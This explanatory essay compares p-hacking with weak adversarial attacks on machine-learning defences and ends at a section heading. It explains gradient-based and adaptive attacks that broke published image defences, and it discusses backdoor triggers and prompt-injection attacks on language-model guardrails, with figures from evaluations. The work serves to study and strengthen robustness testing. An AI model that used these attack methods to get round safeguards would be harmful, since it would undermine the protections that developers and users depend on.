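# Where the comparison between p-hacking and weak adversarial attacks breaks down

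## P-hacking, weak attacks and why the two are compared

P-hacking is trying several analyses or data-collection choices and reporting one that reaches statistical significance. The term comes from psychology. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn demonstrated the damage in 2011 and named the practice afterwards, as they recount in their 2017 review, *Psychology's Renaissance*. Research on machine-learning security has a similar problem. Researchers build defences meant to stop an attacker from fooling a model with slightly altered inputs, and they usually test a defence by attacking it themselves. If their attacks are weak, the defence survives and looks stronger than it is.

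In both fields, the people who hope for a result also run the test that produces it, and both fields have published many results that later did not hold up. The comparison also suggests that the remedies psychologists adopted against p-hacking would help against weak attacks. Whether that follows depends on how each error comes about, which in turn depends on some basic statistics and on what it means to attack a model.

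### Significance tests and their errors

Suppose a researcher suspects that a coin is biased and tosses it 20 times. The null hypothesis, the claim a test assumes until there is strong enough evidence against it, is that the coin is fair. The coin lands heads 15 times. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is the probability that a fair coin gives 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer, which is about 0.041. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less and call the result statistically significant. With 14 heads, the p-value would have been about 0.115, and the researcher would not have rejected the null hypothesis.

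The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or Type I error, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, as when the researcher declares a fair coin biased. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, as when the researcher misses a biased coin. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis at 15 or more heads, or 5 or fewer, will declare about 4% of fair coins biased.

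The same rule misses slightly biased coins more often than heavily biased ones. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 20 tosses, the power is about 62% against a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, but only about 13% against one that lands heads 60% of the time, so the researcher will miss the smaller bias about 87% of the time. More data raise the power. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, simulated thousands of studies of a real effect half a standard deviation in size. Studies with 16 observations detected it 46% of the time, and those with 32 detected it 78% of the time.

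These percentages describe a procedure over many repetitions and rest on assumptions about what the researcher did. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation, of which the null hypothesis is only one. Another is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A p-value may therefore be small because the null hypothesis is false or because the researcher selected it for being small, and a reader can't tell which from the p-value alone.

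### How search produces false positives

The cost of picking out small p-values is easy to calculate when the tests are independent of one another. A single test of a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level has a probability of 0.95 of correctly finding nothing. The probability that *k* independent tests all find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The probability of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

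1 − 0.95^*k*, or in general 1 − (1 − α)^*k*, where α is the significance level of each test.

When there is no real effect and each independent test uses a 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests, 64% for 20 and above 99% for 100. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018) derive the 64% figure in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* for a study comparing the activity of 20 genes in patients and healthy people. A reader who sees only the one significant test will take the risk of a false positive to be 5%.

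Larger samples don't protect against this, because each test keeps its 5% error rate whatever the sample size. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated 12 p-hacking strategies. When a simulated researcher measured ten uncorrelated outcomes and reported any significant ones, the false-positive rate rose to roughly 40%, as the formula predicts, with either 30 or 300 people per group.

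P-hacking usually relies on researcher degrees of freedom, the choices researchers have in collecting, analysing and reporting data, rather than on running 20 unrelated tests. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), the paper that led psychology to confront the problem, gives an everyday example. In roughly 30 articles that analysed reaction times, researchers had discarded responses as "too fast" under many different rules, including the fastest 2.5%, anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, or anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is plainly wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one happens to give a significant result.

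To measure the effect, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 random samples for each of several scenarios. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 observations. All the data came from the same distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. They then simulated four common kinds of researcher flexibility and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

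| Flexibility the researcher uses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Testing two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Two outcomes and added observations | 14.4% |
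| Two outcomes, added observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of these liberties looks harmless alone, but together they make a false positive more likely than a correct finding of no effect. The simple formula overstates the false-positive rate when tests share data. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 14.3% of the time, but in the simulations, testing two related outcomes and their average did so only 9.5% of the time. Tests that share data tend to succeed or fail together, so each extra one raises the rate less than an independent test would.

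Adding observations after a disappointing result is a form of optional stopping, the practice of deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results. One extra look raises the false positive rate only to 7.7%, and Simmons et al. report that many colleagues thought the practice trivial. They therefore simulated a more persistent researcher, who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after adding each observation per group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This researcher gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. Starting with 20 per group lowers the rate to 16.3%, and starting with 10 but testing only after every 20 additions lowers it to 12.7%. The p-value fluctuates as data accumulate, so each test is another chance for it to fall below 0.05, and the researcher stops as soon as it does. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that with unlimited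 data and patience, the researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually.

Simmons and colleagues also ran real experiments. In one, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7. The students then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After the researchers adjusted for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles averaged 20.1 years old, compared with 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot make people younger, and the experimenters had assigned the songs at random, so only chance could have produced the difference.

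The same paper then gives the full account. The study had 34 students and a third song, the children's tune "Hot Potato", which the first version left out. The experimenters analysed the data after about every ten participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. They also asked ten other questions, including the students' political orientation and the square root of 100, and could have used any of them as an outcome or an adjustment. Without the adjustment for father's age, the two groups averaged 20.3 and 21.2 years and the p-value was 0.33. Every statement in the first version was true, and it included everything the reporting standards of the time required.

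This kind of search also explains why nearly all published psychology studies reported significant results, even though most were too small to have much power. Nelson and colleagues think that when a first analysis disappoints, researchers usually try another rather than abandon the study. On their account, the file drawer is filled with failed analyses of published studies, whereas the usual explanation had been that it held whole studies that failed and were never published.

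### Attacking an image classifier

The other half of the comparison concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets them wrong. In the standard images used for recognizing handwritten digits, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, takes the usual case in which an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3, so a black pixel can become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7. A person still recognizes a 7 altered in this way, but Carlini shows one that a simple classifier reads as a 0.

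The limits are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, asks authors to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to cause any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Here the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. Following a principle from cryptography, the guide assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defender cannot count on keeping the design secret. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for example by swapping the 7 for a picture of a 0.

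An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples within a threat model. There are too many permitted alterations of several hundred pixels to try them all, so a common method uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings any pixel that has moved by more than 0.3 back to that limit, and repeats the process many times. A directed search like this may find a rare fault quickly, but random changes would probably miss it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

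Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still gets right under the worst alteration the threat model allows. Finding the true worst case for each image is usually computationally infeasible, so researchers report measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that survive the attacks they actually run. Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images and the model still classifies 900 of them correctly. Measured robust accuracy is 90%, but if adversarial examples exist for 500 of those 900 images, robust accuracy is only 40%. An attack that misses adversarial examples within the threat model is called a weak attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that researchers demonstrate robustness for an image by showing that an attack finds nothing, but a stronger attack might still find something.

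The gap can be very wide. Carlini examined a defence accepted in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. A classifier shown identical grey squares can only guess, and with ten digits it will be right at most 10% of the time. The evaluation had therefore missed an attack that requires no searching. When Carlini changed one line of the paper's evaluation code, the accuracy fell to zero.

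An attack's strength also depends on the defence it faces. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so an attack that follows the gradient fails to find them. Against such a defence, a procedure that easily defeats an ordinary classifier is a weak attack. An attacker who knows how the defence works can get round it, for instance by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs on many slightly different inputs. An attack designed for the particular defence it is run against is called adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which exposed useless gradients in a series of published defences, requires that an adaptive attack be designed after the defence is completely specified and that only the threat model restrict the attacker. Carlini and colleagues regard tests that use only non-adaptive attacks as having "very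 limited utility".

### The comparison as an argument

A typical defence paper makes a claim such as "95% accurate when an attacker can change each pixel by 0.3". Its authors chose the attacks behind that number, decided how long to run them and then wrote up the result. Spelled out, the case for treating this as a relative of p-hacking has four premises:

1. The authors have undisclosed latitude in how they carry out the test.
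2. They benefit from one outcome of it.
3. The latitude biases the published claim towards that outcome.
4. The faults are therefore of one kind and call for the same remedies.

Machine learning researchers already borrow the vocabulary of p-hacking for other practices. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of researcher degrees of freedom and list 44 ways in which researchers can inflate a model's reported performance. The list doesn't include weak attacks, but it does include "baseline nerfing", which is spending less effort on tuning a competitor's method than on one's own. Weak attacks are similar in that researchers testing their own defence control the strength of the attack. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of training methods that add random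 noise to protect the people in the training data, borrows from p-hacking more directly. It describes "seed hacking", running the same method with many random starting points and reporting the luckiest, as a loose analogue of p-hacking. To simulate it, the researchers drew 10 of 500 training runs at random, kept the best three and tested whether the method now appeared to beat the baseline. They repeated this 1,000 times. With honestly chosen seeds, about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons should come out significant by luck. Seed hacking is very close to p-hacking because researchers get more chances of a fluke with each extra run, and then report the fluke.

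Weak attacks fit the pattern less obviously, but the latitude is certainly there. Authors choose which attacks to run, how many steps each one takes, how large the steps are, where the search starts and what measure of error it tries to increase. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report all these settings and to check that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack more successful. The latitude extends beyond the attack as well. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) in full

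Inconsistencies in how researchers test robustness can severely distort the results. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studied a guardrail meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail showed a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot during scoring. The word "undisclosed" needs some qualification, because a defence paper normally names the attacks it used, whereas readers of the Beatles experiment had no way of knowing about "Hot Potato". But a defence paper can leave out the attacks its authors tried and dropped, and how hard they worked on the ones they kept.

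Psychologists and researchers who build defences face similar incentives, which can lead to p-hacking and weak attacks even when no one acts in bad faith. Simmons and colleagues note that prestigious psychology journals seldom publish findings of no effect, so a psychologist without a significant result has little to submit. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes how someone who has spent six months building a defence would have nothing to publish if an attack on it succeeded. Leech and colleagues attribute much of the trouble in machine learning to a publication process in which the designers of a method certify its performance themselves.

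There is good evidence that this latitude biases published claims in the authors' favour. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reviewed the 13 defence papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Nine were within their scope because they assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and offered no mathematical proof of robustness. Six of the nine defences dropped to roughly 0% accuracy under attack, and a seventh broke in part. Two years later, Carlini and three colleagues tested 13 newer defences and broke them all, although ten of the 13 research teams had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Carlini's group picked defences that looked interesting, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that sincere attempts at adaptive attacks often fall short.

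The problem persists in research on language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes work to protect Google's model from instructions hidden in the material it reads, finds that many academic evaluations still rely on non-adaptive attacks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor evaluation held back progress even on defending against small changes to images, and that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve.

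There is also strong evidence that p-hacking biases results, but how much this matters in practice is less certain. In a survey cited by Nelson and colleagues, about 65% of psychologists admitted to leaving an outcome measure out of a report. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, searched the text of published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science. However, they judged its effect to be weak compared with the real effects being studied, and thought it unlikely to have drastically changed the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool many studies. The error can be much larger for a broken defence, whose accuracy can drop from a reported 60% to zero.

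The premises about latitude, benefit and bias largely hold, so the dispute is over how the bias arises and whether a shared bias calls for a shared remedy. Simmons and colleagues proposed remedies that include fixing the rule for ending data collection in advance, listing every variable, reporting every condition and showing the results without any adjustment. These measures limit the search for a significant result or expose it, which makes sense when searching creates the error. Each extra analysis gives a psychologist another chance of a false positive. But when a defence's author runs another valid attack and counts every image that any attack has broken, the measured robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

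## Why too little search overstates robustness

Writing the definition of robust accuracy as a formula shows why another valid attack can never raise the measured figure.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Suppose a test set has *n* images. Call the *i*th image *xᵢ* and its correct label *yᵢ*. Let *S*(*xᵢ*) be the set of all versions of that image that the threat model permits, including the unaltered one. Let *c*(*x′*, *yᵢ*) be 1 if the model gives the version *x′* the correct label and 0 if it does not. Then

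robust accuracy = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *i* of [ the minimum of *c*(*x′*, *yᵢ*) over every *x′* in *S*(*xᵢ*) ].

The minimum is 1 if the model classifies every permitted version of the image correctly, and 0 if it misclassifies even one. Carlini and colleagues give a closely related formula that uses the size of the model's error instead of whether the model is right or wrong.

Nobody can compute this minimum by testing every permitted version of an image. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each in one of 256 shades. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel can take at least 77 different shades. The number of permitted versions of one image then has more than 1,400 digits.

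An attack examines only a tiny part of this set and produces one version of the image, *a*(*xᵢ*). For a set of attacks *A*, researchers therefore compute

measured robust accuracy = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *i* of [ the minimum of *c*(*a*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) over every attack *a* in *A* ].

If the attacks are valid, every version they produce belongs to *S*(*xᵢ*). The lowest value among some members of a set cannot be lower than the lowest value among all of them, so the measured value for each image is at least as high as the true one. The same is true of the average over all the images, which means measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

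Adding an attack to *A* adds one more version of each image to the comparison. The minimum for an image can stay the same or drop from 1 to 0, but it cannot rise from 0 to 1. Each new attack therefore lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, and no number of valid attacks can push it below the true value. The argument fails only if an attack violates the threat model or if someone misjudges whether it succeeded.

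### Combining attacks

Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 unaltered images. Attack A breaks 300 of them, attack B breaks 250, and together they break 450. A researcher who reports only the stronger attack will measure a robust accuracy of 70%. If an image counts as broken when either attack breaks it, the figure is 55%. Attack B lowers the figure even though it is weaker than A, because it breaks 150 images that A missed.

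Many papers used to report the higher figure. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes the usual practice as listing the model's error rate under each attack and judging the defence by the worst rate. In the paper's extreme example, each of 1,000 attacks breaks exactly one of 1,000 images, and no two break the same one. The model is 99.9% accurate under every attack, but its robust accuracy is zero.

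Counting image by image assumes that an attacker can try several attacks on the same image and use whichever works. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private. Goodfellow notes that other attackers may not be able to, for example because they see the image only moments before they have to act, or because a service bans accounts that seem to be experimenting. Most of the defences discussed here claim to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and for those 55% is the right figure to report.

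### A larger test set does not help

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that testing a model with an attack produces errors that always favour the defence. A model's "obscurity" to an attack is their term for the gap between its true vulnerability and the vulnerability that the attack reveals. Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure. A researcher counts the correct answers on a sample of images, and the resulting estimate is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low. More images make it more precise.

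In the example with 1,000 images, the 55% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. With 100,000 images, that would shrink to about 0.3 points. But if a third attack could break another 200 of the original 1,000 images, robust accuracy on them is at most 35%, and a larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Larger samples don't protect against p-hacking either, because in both cases they leave the search unchanged.

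An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and mathematical proof can supply a lower one. For some models, a program can prove that no permitted alteration of a particular image changes the answer, and the share of images with such a proof is the lower bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. One of its tests used image classifiers that researchers had trained with such proofs in mind. The test's designer took the program that later won the contest and ran it on 10,000 small colour photographs, allowing 1,000 seconds for each and letting the attacker change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. For one classifier, the program proved that 66.04% of the photographs were safe and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the classifier's robust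 accuracy on those photographs must lie between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the same network, the range was 60.28% to 74.61%.

Carlini and colleagues add that such a proof covers only the images in the test set, not new ones. The proofs are also slow to compute, even for fairly small networks. Most defence papers rely on attacks, so they have only the upper bound on robustness.

### "An effect exists" and "no attack exists"

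A p-hacked paper claims that an effect exists. Its evidence is a significant result picked from many noisy ones, and chance produces significant results at a predictable rate even when there is no effect. A defence paper claims that, for some images, no permitted alteration fools the model. If the measured robust accuracy is 55% on 1,000 images, the model failed on 450, and the paper makes this claim separately for each of the other 550. The evidence for each claim is that somebody searched for such an alteration and found none.

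Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none can. In a talk on the paper, the researchers concluded that an evaluation should try to show that the defence is wrong, and fail to do so.

The formula for repeated significance tests also applies to repeated attacks, but the result means the opposite. If a psychologist tests 20 true null hypotheses, every hit is a fluke, so the 64% chance of at least one hit is the chance of having a false finding to publish.

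Suppose an adversarial example exists for a certain image, and an attack has a 5% chance of finding it each time it starts from a new random point. A researcher who runs the attack once will wrongly count the image as safe 95% of the time. Twenty runs will find the example 64% of the time, and 100 runs more than 99% of the time. Any example the attack finds is real, so each additional run makes the researcher more likely to get the right answer.

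A p-hacker who runs enough analyses will eventually get a significant result, even when there is no real effect. But an attacker will never find an adversarial example if the model classifies every permitted version of the image correctly. So running more analyses helps someone who wants a significant result, while someone who wants to report high robustness benefits from running fewer attacks.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has some chance of success. Attacks that work in nearly the same way tend to fail on the same images, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating them as a diverse set. If a defence makes the gradient useless, an attack that follows the gradient may have almost no chance of success on any run, and repeating it 100 times will help very little. The number of attacks in a paper is therefore a poor guide to how thorough the search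 was.

### Checking what a search has found

An adversarial example is easy to check. Anyone with the model and the original image can confirm that no pixel has changed by more than the limit, then run the model to see whether it gives the wrong answer. The result doesn't depend on how the attacker found the altered image or how many attempts failed first.

A significant p-value is different, because its meaning depends on the failed attempts. In the Beatles experiment, repeating the published analysis on the same 20 students would again give a p-value of 0.040, because the arithmetic was correct. A full list of the analyses would give readers good reason to doubt the result, but they would need new students to find out whether the song had any effect.

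The verification contest's rules include this asymmetry. For each problem, a program reports either that a property holds or that some input violates it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two programs disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept the claim of a violation if and only if the program supplies an input that violates the property. They check this by running the input through the network themselves, ignoring the output the program reported.

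They have no comparable check for the answer that no such input exists. Requiring programs to supply a proof that others can verify is still a long-term goal. For now, the rules discourage wrong answers by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the 13 programs in the main part of the 2026 contest gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

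Borderline adversarial examples can still be awkward to check. Computers round numbers, so two software packages may run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs. If the input lies very close to where the model changes its answer, only one may report an error. The contest's organisers handle this by fixing the software version. They don't penalise a program whose counterexample misses by no more than 0.0001, but they also don't use that counterexample to mark another program wrong.

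### What stronger attacks did to published defences

If published robustness figures are upper bounds, stronger attacks should lower many of them and raise none. Two research groups tested this in early 2018, using different methods. Uesato and colleagues re-examined five defences with attacks that did not depend on the model's exact gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covered nine defences, including four of those five. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack. For the first column of figures, Uesato's group used the same kind of attack as the original papers but ran it under common conditions.

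| Defence | Original kind of attack | Uesato and colleagues | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it | 75% | below 10% | 9% |
| Transforming the image in a way that blocks the gradient | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Transforming the image at random | 36% | below 1% | 0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | not tested |
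| Adversarial training | 47% | below 47% | 47% |

The two groups sometimes gave the attacker different limits, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, four defences lost most or all of their apparent robustness, and the groups got nearly the same result when they tested the same defence.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it classifies them correctly, was the exception, as neither group lowered its figure appreciably. The 47% is still an upper bound, since a third method might lower it, but it is much better supported than the original 75% for PixelDefend.

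In the larger of the two studies, the group broke seven of the nine defences it tested, and all seven relied on useless gradients. One of the seven broke only in part and kept an accuracy of 55%. Because the group tested every defence within its scope rather than picking weak ones, seven in nine is a fair measure of the failure rate at that conference, though it covers only one year and a small number of papers.

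The researchers kept to the limits each defence paper had set, because an adversarial example outside those limits would not have lowered the bound. Carlini and colleagues mention that the group spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them.

Researchers who built later defences knew about this result, and many responded to it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The study broke all 13 defences it tested without needing new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers already had the right tools but were not using them thoroughly enough.

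One of the 13 was an ensemble, a group of models that classify each image jointly. Its designers trained the models to differ from one another, hoping that no single alteration would fool them all. They tested it with many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy at one of the limits they considered. However, three of the main attacks were nearly identical, and the designers stopped each of them after only a few steps.

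Tramèr and colleagues began with the designers' own code and models. Letting the attack take larger steps reduced the accuracy to 26%. Running it for longer lowered the accuracy to 20% and then to 10%, after which even longer runs made no difference. Repeating the attack from new starting points lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that searches quite differently, which lowered the accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

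Every number in this sequence was a correct upper bound on the robust accuracy for those images, but only the last, zero, is certain to equal it, because accuracy cannot be negative. At 10%, a single run of one attack had stopped finding new adversarial examples, and a researcher who stopped there could have mistaken 10% for the true robust accuracy.

Some of the other defended models kept part of their accuracy under attack, but often no more than they would have kept without the defence. One defence, which blends each image with others before classifying it, was reported to have about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, close to the underlying model's 42.5% without the defence.

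They also contacted the designers of all 13 defences and offered to share their code or the adversarial examples. One team never replied, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Both sides could run the same image through the same model. Disputes over failed replications in psychology are seldom settled so easily, because a new study's sample can differ from the original by chance, or its procedure can differ in some detail.

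### Recent evaluations

Too little search is still common in newer areas of research, such as defences against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image. To say a defence works is to make the same kind of negative claim, that no backdoor within the threat model will survive it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on these defences, published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at leading AI and security conferences. Most of the papers tested between one and five attacks. The two most popular attacks date from 2017, and the newest of the five most popular dates from 2021.

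About 58% of the defences in the survey were tested against an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The survey's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences this way, which greatly overstates the problem relative to its own count. Still, about four in ten papers omitted the most important test, and the history of image defences suggests that many of the others did not test thoroughly enough.

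Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which show how a narrow choice of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, two defences cut the success rate of attacks with simple triggers to 1% or less, while the models still classified 60–70% of ordinary images correctly. A researcher who tested only those attacks would have reported almost complete protection. A subtler attack, which leaves the labels in the training data correct, got past defences that inspect the image or the model's parameters. Some other defences stopped it but reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images to less than 10%.

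Even a researcher who wants a strong attack can find it hard to choose one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* observes that researchers proposing new attacks on image classifiers test them on different models, define success differently and allow different amounts of computation. Some attack code also contains errors. A defence's author may therefore pick an attack that its inventors described as the best available and still end up with a weak one.

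Researchers who defend language models often test against a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It compared a benchmark's built-in attacks with adaptive ones that respond to the defence. On one small model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with the fixed attacks to 41.8% with the adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time even against the defences that had looked best in tests with the fixed list.

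The gap can be far wider when attackers have more resources. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent language model defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

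## Which statistical error a weak attack resembles

Most of those 12 defences had seemed robust only because the original attacks on them were weak. Calling a defence robust because a weak attack failed is either a false positive or a false negative, depending on the null hypothesis.

### Two null hypotheses

For a single image, the null hypothesis can be that the defence is robust, meaning that no permitted alteration of the image fools the model. An attack that finds an adversarial example rejects this hypothesis. An attack that finds nothing fails to reject it, which is a false negative if an adversarial example exists. The attack's power is the probability that it finds an adversarial example if there is one.

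*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* argues for the opposite null hypothesis, that the defence is not robust. It compares a defence to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. A critic can reject a proof by pointing out a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false, but critics of a defence have had to produce the adversarial examples themselves. Under the paper's null hypothesis, the defence's designers must supply good evidence that it is robust, and a flaw in their evaluation is reason enough not to believe them. Designers who declare a non-robust defence robust because a weak attack failed have then rejected a true null hypothesis, which is a false positive.

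| Result | Null hypothesis: robust | Null hypothesis: not robust |
|---|---|---|
| The attack finds an adversarial example | Correct rejection | Correct failure to reject |
| The attack misses an adversarial example that exists | False negative | False positive |
| No adversarial example exists, and the attack finds none | Correct failure to reject | Correct rejection |

The probability of the mistake is the same whether it is called a false positive or a false negative. In the earlier calculation, each run of an attack had a 5% chance of finding an existing adversarial example, so a single run misses it 95% of the time. That 95% is the false-negative rate if the null hypothesis is "robust" and the false-positive rate if it is "not robust". Getting the rate below the usual 5% would take 59 independent runs, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048.

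A weak attack's result can therefore be called a false positive, like a p-hacked result, but the two have different causes. Running extra tests produces the p-hacker's false positives, whereas running the attack more times would help prevent this one. Under either null hypothesis, the weak attack's error comes from a test that is not sensitive enough.

The choice of null hypothesis still matters because it determines what people believe when the evidence is poor. If the default is "robust", a defence still counts as robust after any failed attack, however weak. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of power with Egon Pearson, warned against this reasoning in the 1950s. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) recounts that Neyman thought it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed just because a test had failed to reject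 it. He would accept that conclusion only if the test had a high probability, say 0.95 or more, of detecting an appreciable error in the hypothesis. A researcher who follows this advice will demand a powerful attack whichever null hypothesis they start from.

### When researchers hope to find nothing

P-hackers usually want a significant result, but in some tests researchers hope for a nonsignificant one. Suppose biologists alter the testosterone levels of some male animals to see how this affects their mating success. In many species larger males are more attractive to females, so the biologists test whether the treated and untreated males differ in size. A significant difference would give reviewers a reason to doubt the experiment.

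Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, introduced the term "reverse p-hacking" for manipulating data or analyses until an unwelcome difference is no longer significant. If researchers assign animals to groups at random and report every check for differences between the groups, about 5% of the checks should be significant by chance. Chuard and colleagues searched 1,805 articles from three leading journals in behavioural ecology and found 250 with usable data. About 12.5 of these should have reported a significant difference by chance alone, but only four did (P = 0.005). The real shortfall is probably larger, because the articles averaged about two checks each, and each check could have produced a significant difference by chance.

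The significant results may be missing because authors left those checks out of their articles (selective reporting) or changed the data until the difference stopped being significant (reverse p-hacking). Someone who drops one animal at a time and stops as soon as the p-value passes 0.05 will usually end up only just above it. Chuard and colleagues therefore looked for a pile-up of p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, but they found fewer there than between 0.10 and 0.15. Although they consider selective reporting the simplest explanation, they could not rule out reverse p-hacking, because many kinds of manipulation would push the p-value well past 0.10.

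A defence's author also hopes that a test will find nothing, and could get that result by either method. Running ten attacks and reporting only the ones that failed would be selective reporting. Reducing the number of steps in an attack until the model's accuracy recovers would be reverse p-hacking.

A reverse p-hacker begins with an unwelcome result and searches for an analysis that makes it go away. Most weak attacks require neither the unwelcome result nor the search. Someone testing their own defence can run one badly chosen attack, see it fail and publish. The inflated figure for the ensemble described earlier, for instance, could have come from the first attempt.

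The hidden results also differ. If the biologists assigned animals at random, a significant difference in size is due to chance, although it may still distort that experiment. An adversarial example that an author leaves out shows a real fault in the model, which will still be there when somebody else attacks the model.

Chuard and colleagues could detect the shortfall because they knew how many significant results to expect from honest reporting. Nobody knows how many attacks on new defences should succeed, so counting the failures in published papers wouldn't show whether authors had hidden any successes.

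### Trials that aim to show no important difference

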